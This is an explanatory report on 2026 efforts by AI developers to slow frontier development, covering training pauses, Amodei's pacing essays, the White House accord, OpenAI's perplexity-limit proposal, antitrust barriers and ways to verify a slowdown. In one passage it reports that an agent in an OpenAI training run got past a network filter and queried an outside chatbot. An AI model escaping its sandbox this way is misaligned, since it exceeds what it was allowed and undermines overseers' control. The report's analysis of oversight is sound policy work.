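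On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

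Anthropic had found similar but less severe incidents of its own. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

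None of these pauses depended on what a rival did. They weaken the petition's premise that competition keeps any one company from slowing down, because two leading companies soon slowed down and remained among the leaders. But the pauses were short or covered only part of the work, so they do not show that a company could stop for a year without falling behind.

### Twelfth of September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and how it trains models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did, but the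 other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

Amodei argued that extra time had become much more useful. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous behavior. Current models give them plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to keep training models but take longer over each one.

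Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Only Altman matched the one concrete commitment. He promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, published that month in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

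Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI paused again later in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Altman and Brockman later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI had made this pause "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and OpenAI's own account is again the main evidence for what stopped and for how long.

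On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. This was the first time all the main American rivals had accepted the same text, but they agreed to oversight inside each company, not to slower development.

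### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was taking several further steps alone. The company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions.

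He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. The actual delay is probably shorter, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

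Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. The objection is sound, but the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing gives one independent reason to believe the delay happened. In it, Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something.

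After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to a control rod that slows a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt because the delay grows with the danger. Researchers still have the previous model during the wait. If the new one would make research 20 percent faster, they need 14 days for work that would otherwise take about 11.7, so they lose a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they lose a week, or 45 days if the wait is 90 days. The 14-day rule therefore barely slows Anthropic today and would slow it noticeably only if its models began to speed up research much more than they do now.

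Outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait either. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research, and Tech Trenches found no plan to publish a log of how staff use the new model during it.

Amodei expects some practices to spread through recruitment. He asks people who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a reason to copy a first step even if they do not trust Anthropic, whereas Osgood's theory relied on reducing mistrust. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the mechanism but points out that Anthropic also draws others into a race toward superintelligence by staying at the front.

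### OpenAI's common limit

OpenAI's main proposal came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a lower score means better predictions.

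GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. If the figures use natural logarithms, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. A model at 0.76, or 47 percent, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be.

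This is again an entry condition, since OpenAI did not promise to stop alone at any score. It published its own scores without waiting for others, although competitors can see from them how far it has come. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman repeated the call for shared limits, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asked every leading company to make the same commitment.

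Perplexity would be difficult to use as a limit because it depends on how each company's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens would have an average loss of 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 800 would average 0.95 and look much weaker. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a test passage, and a company near the limit would benefit from one that made its model look worse.

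The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model could reason through far harder problems. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Microsoft's AI chief and researchers at Google DeepMind expressed doubts about OpenAI's proposal to tie industry AI limits to perplexity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI did not say who would verify the milestone for going further, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other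 developer that had agreed to the idea.

| Step in 2026 | Conditional on rivals? | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Yes | None until others act | Nothing to check yet | OpenAI endorsed the general idea in July |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | No | Weeks of some training | Mostly from OpenAI's own account | Anthropic paused some work in August for its own reasons |
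| Embedded evaluators, September | No | Access to company secrets | Partly, through the evaluators | OpenAI promised the same |
| White House accord, September | Signed jointly | Audits and internal controls | Depends on the auditors | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | No | Up to six weeks or more | Only through its filing to investors | None reported |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | No | A few days per model | No | None reported |
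| OpenAI's common limits, November | Yes | Publishing its scores | No agreed measure yet | None reported |

### Google, Meta, xAI and China

After Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. The releases show that Google was not holding back products, but they are weak evidence of whether it slowed its research, since companies start training a model well before they release it. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, but has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

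xAI was silent in July. Musk's agreement in September and his company's signature on the accord went further, but neither committed the company to a slower pace. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that people must never accept handing society over to AI, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* in the Chinese edition of UA.News. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected the case for slowing down. The chipmaker earns its money from the construction boom that a slowdown would hurt.

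Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts that this limits what American companies can do. He argues that Chinese projects will pass them if they slow down by more than their lead. He says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would use up six months after four models.

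That calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep the same pace. They might slow down without an agreement if they depend on learning from American models or if export controls keep them short of chips. Amodei wants the United States to maintain those controls while it seeks cooperation on safety. These aims partly conflict, because a country that is behind has little reason to join a slowdown that preserves its rival's lead. The Soviet Union was behind when it stopped testing in 1958, but it also expected political gains and left the moratorium when those gains faded.

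The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an international slowdown in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability appear in one country or worldwide. Unlike a domestic limit, an international one would remove the worry about who gets ahead, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that domestic rules may have to come first. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July petition, thought the United States and China alone would be enough to begin with, because many other countries would follow them.

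The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's idea from June as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. The White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help after an accident but does not limit AI training.

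### Why rivals cannot simply agree

American competition law makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A company may delay a model on its own, but if three companies agree to delay theirs, customers could claim that they conspired to keep better products off the market.

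A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow development. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids endangered public safety. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Common safety standards are easier to defend, because they can benefit customers and courts weigh them case by case.

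Commercial interests are another reason for suspicion. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the AI companies because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors could see a clearer path to profit if the companies stopped racing. UA.News' Chinese edition, which reports his argument, adds that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei had written in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

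Congress could solve the problem by passing a law that requires the slowdown, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with one another. Informal encouragement from officials gives them much less protection. Current law favors unilateral steps and discourages binding mutual offers like those that produced so much cooperation in Reischmann's experiments.

### What an inspector could see

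Anthropic conceded in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case where verification succeeded, but noted that governments took decades to build such verification systems and the trust they require.

Computation is the easiest part of AI training to measure. If 100,000 chips each carry out 400 trillion operations a second, they complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If an agreement forbade training runs of that size, a company with 10,000 hidden chips would need about two and a half years to complete one. Inspectors would therefore have to find most, but not all, of the advanced chips. Large data centers are hard to conceal because they need so much electricity.

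Finding the chips does not show what they are used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Better training methods also weaken a limit on computation. If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the 10,000 hidden chips could train it in 90 days. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to computation as a measure, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right one.

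Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses its chips. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to enforce a precise speed limit. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

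Secrecy limits AI inspections much as it limited nuclear ones. A satellite may detect a data center, but only someone with access can identify a forbidden training run, and confidentiality may keep that person from proving it to a rival. Evaluators also cannot rule out a secret project at a company or in a country that does not admit them. They could do much to verify a slowdown among the few American companies that have promised access, but those companies would learn nothing from this about AI development in China.

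### Restraint or regulatory capture?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and thought the company's leaders meant what they said. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

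By that test Anthropic did fairly well, since it delayed a training run before any law required it. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Embedded evaluators and government tests cost a rich company roughly as much as a poor one, so they are a heavier burden on a newcomer trying to reach the frontier than on Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. By contrast, the waiting period falls hardest on the companies whose new models speed up research most, so it would be an odd rule for Anthropic to ask for if it wanted only to protect its position.

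The economist Alex Tabarrok offers another reason for doubt. In his view, companies capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, and they lose influence once the public pays attention to an issue. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complains in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

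Amodei argues that a law is needed because voluntary steps will never bind everyone. Events that autumn support his argument, since rivals praised his essay within hours but none is reported to have matched the delay. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would let an agency block models that cross its thresholds without adequate safeguards. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though he would let the regulator decide where that begins.

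Anthropic had privately asked Congress for less than the speed limit Amodei wants. A 37-page draft bill it had pitched to Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model under the draft, and it would have had to show an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation. Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise that part. Amodei's essay came six weeks later and doesn't cite bill text or a sponsor for the speed limit.
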